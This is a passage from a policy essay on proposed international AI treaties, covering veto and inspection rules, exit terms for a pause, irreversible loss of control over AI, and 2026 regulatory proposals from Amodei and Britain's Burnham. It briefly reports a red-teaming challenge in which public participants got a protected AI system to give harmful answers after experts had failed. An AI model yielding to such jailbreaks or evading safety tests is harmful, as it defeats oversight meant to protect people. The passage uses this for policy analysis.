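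The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, and each could veto any decision. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the changes would expire after 30 days unless both governments approved them. This process would be faster than adjusting the Montreal Protocol but easier to block, since no single country can veto a Montreal adjustment.

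The veto creates a serious gap because challenge inspections would also need the council's unanimous approval. China could block an inspection of a secret site on its territory, and so could the United States. The draft tries to make up for this with permanent inspectors at declared sites, protection for whistleblowers and each country's own spying. Baruch's atomic plan ruled out vetoes on punishment, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Scher and colleagues have chosen terms that a great power might accept, but enforcement against the great powers would be weaker as a result.

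Under the draft agreement, if sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project, members could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never joined. The draft cites the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent. The threat of attack might deter a small country, but attacking a nuclear power could start the kind of war that governments most want to avoid. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that a government could abuse its surveillance powers. They answer that on the present course a handful of people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be worse for freedom.

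The treaty proposals acknowledge that governments are not ready to adopt them, so they outline a path that starts with much smaller steps. The United States and China might begin by promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, then notify each other before large training runs, and only later try out inspections.

The conditional treaty prohibits much less. Companies could train models of any size, but models above a compute threshold, which the draft leaves experts to set, would need audits during development. Public auditors would examine the model's inner workings, and accredited private firms would check the company's security and how it manages risk. If the safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would have to identify their large customers and report how much computing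 power those customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China as members.

The conditional treaty's advantage is that developers lose nothing if their models are safe. But it relies on the institutes to recognise danger, and the British institute doubts that its tests can do that reliably. Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If auditors must show that a model is dangerous, weak tests will let most models through. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to have to show that their models are safe, in which case the same tests could stop almost every model and make the treaty nearly as strict as the ban.

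### How would a pause end?

Finke's study, presented at a workshop in July 2026, compares the exit terms of the main nuclear arms treaties, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. Most let a country leave after giving notice, often on the condition that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. None sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose.

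The ozone treaty hardly needs rules for when to lift its limits, because few people want to go back to CFCs. But many supporters of an AI pause want the benefits of advanced AI once developers can build it safely. Without agreed criteria for ending the pause, companies and governments may refuse to join for fear that it will never end. Governments that do join might relax the limits when they get impatient, whether or not the danger has passed.

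Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their ban, including years of demonstrated success at keeping AI systems to their intended goals and an expert consensus on the methods. Finke shows why such conditions are hard to test. In one experiment, people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to trick a protected AI system into giving harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a treaty that had relied on the first result would have lifted its limits too early.

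Counting harmful incidents would be no better. A low count under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest builder of a frontier data centre has taken about four months, and members would want time to respond if an outsider started building one. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make a departing country give up its large chip clusters first.

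The five-year term makes the limit easier to accept, but it also favors any government that wants the limit to end. That government could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Meanwhile, developers could stockpile chips to use once the limit expired.

### Would governments still be able to act later?

Barnett, who also co-wrote Scher and colleagues' draft, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run the finished model. Inspectors can watch a few hundred large data centres much more easily than every small cluster in the world. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to watch the small clusters.

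Governments also could not undo the mistake by deleting the model, because none could prove to a rival that it had destroyed every copy. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

Barnett sorts the ways of losing control of AI by how easily governments could reverse them. Better algorithms and released models are almost impossible to take back. Chips that have spread into hidden facilities would be difficult to recover. Political obstacles, such as the influence of AI companies or a government's refusal to allow inspectors, are easier to reverse. Waiting for public opinion to change is therefore risky, because by then governments may have lost the technical means to act on it.

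Waiting could also have advantages. Engineers are still developing ways to monitor chips, so a treaty signed in five years might have better tools than one signed now. Evidence of danger may also persuade governments that refuse today. Delay made climate policy easier in one respect, because solar panels became cheap. People can also use the argument "act before it is too late" for almost any policy at any time. It is most convincing for cheap preparations, such as recording where large numbers of chips go and paying for research on inspection, which would be useful whether or not governments ever want a pause. It gives less support to an immediate ban, which would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

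### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In September, after the July letter from AI company employees on pacing automated research, Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly called for slower development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

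In November Amodei proposed that Congress require the leading companies to carry out risk assessments, allow outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government would be able to block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to figures Finke cites. If China did not wait too, a few such pauses could use up that lead, so domestic rules of this kind soon raise the question of a treaty again.

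Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Critics on the left had made a similar complaint. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought President Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

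Anthropic's interests are more mixed than the charge suggests. A rich company could afford compulsory audits more easily than a small rival could, but a waiting period would most disadvantage whoever has the strongest model. DuPont also had commercial reasons to prefer a worldwide limit on CFCs, and the limit was still a good idea. The ozone treaty's members took advice from industry engineers but made the decisions themselves. Treating AI companies the same way is a better safeguard than ignoring them, because they know more about their models than anyone else.

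Britain has the most ambitious diplomatic plan. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, first offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global AI deal in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

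- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is drafting international standards for governments to discuss, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

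So far the compact has no numerical limits, inspectors or penalties, which makes it more like the Vienna Convention than the Montreal Protocol. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the compact needs the United States and China to join. Both belong to the G20, but the G20 decides by consensus, the same rule that let a few governments block the main agreement at the 2026 climate conference.
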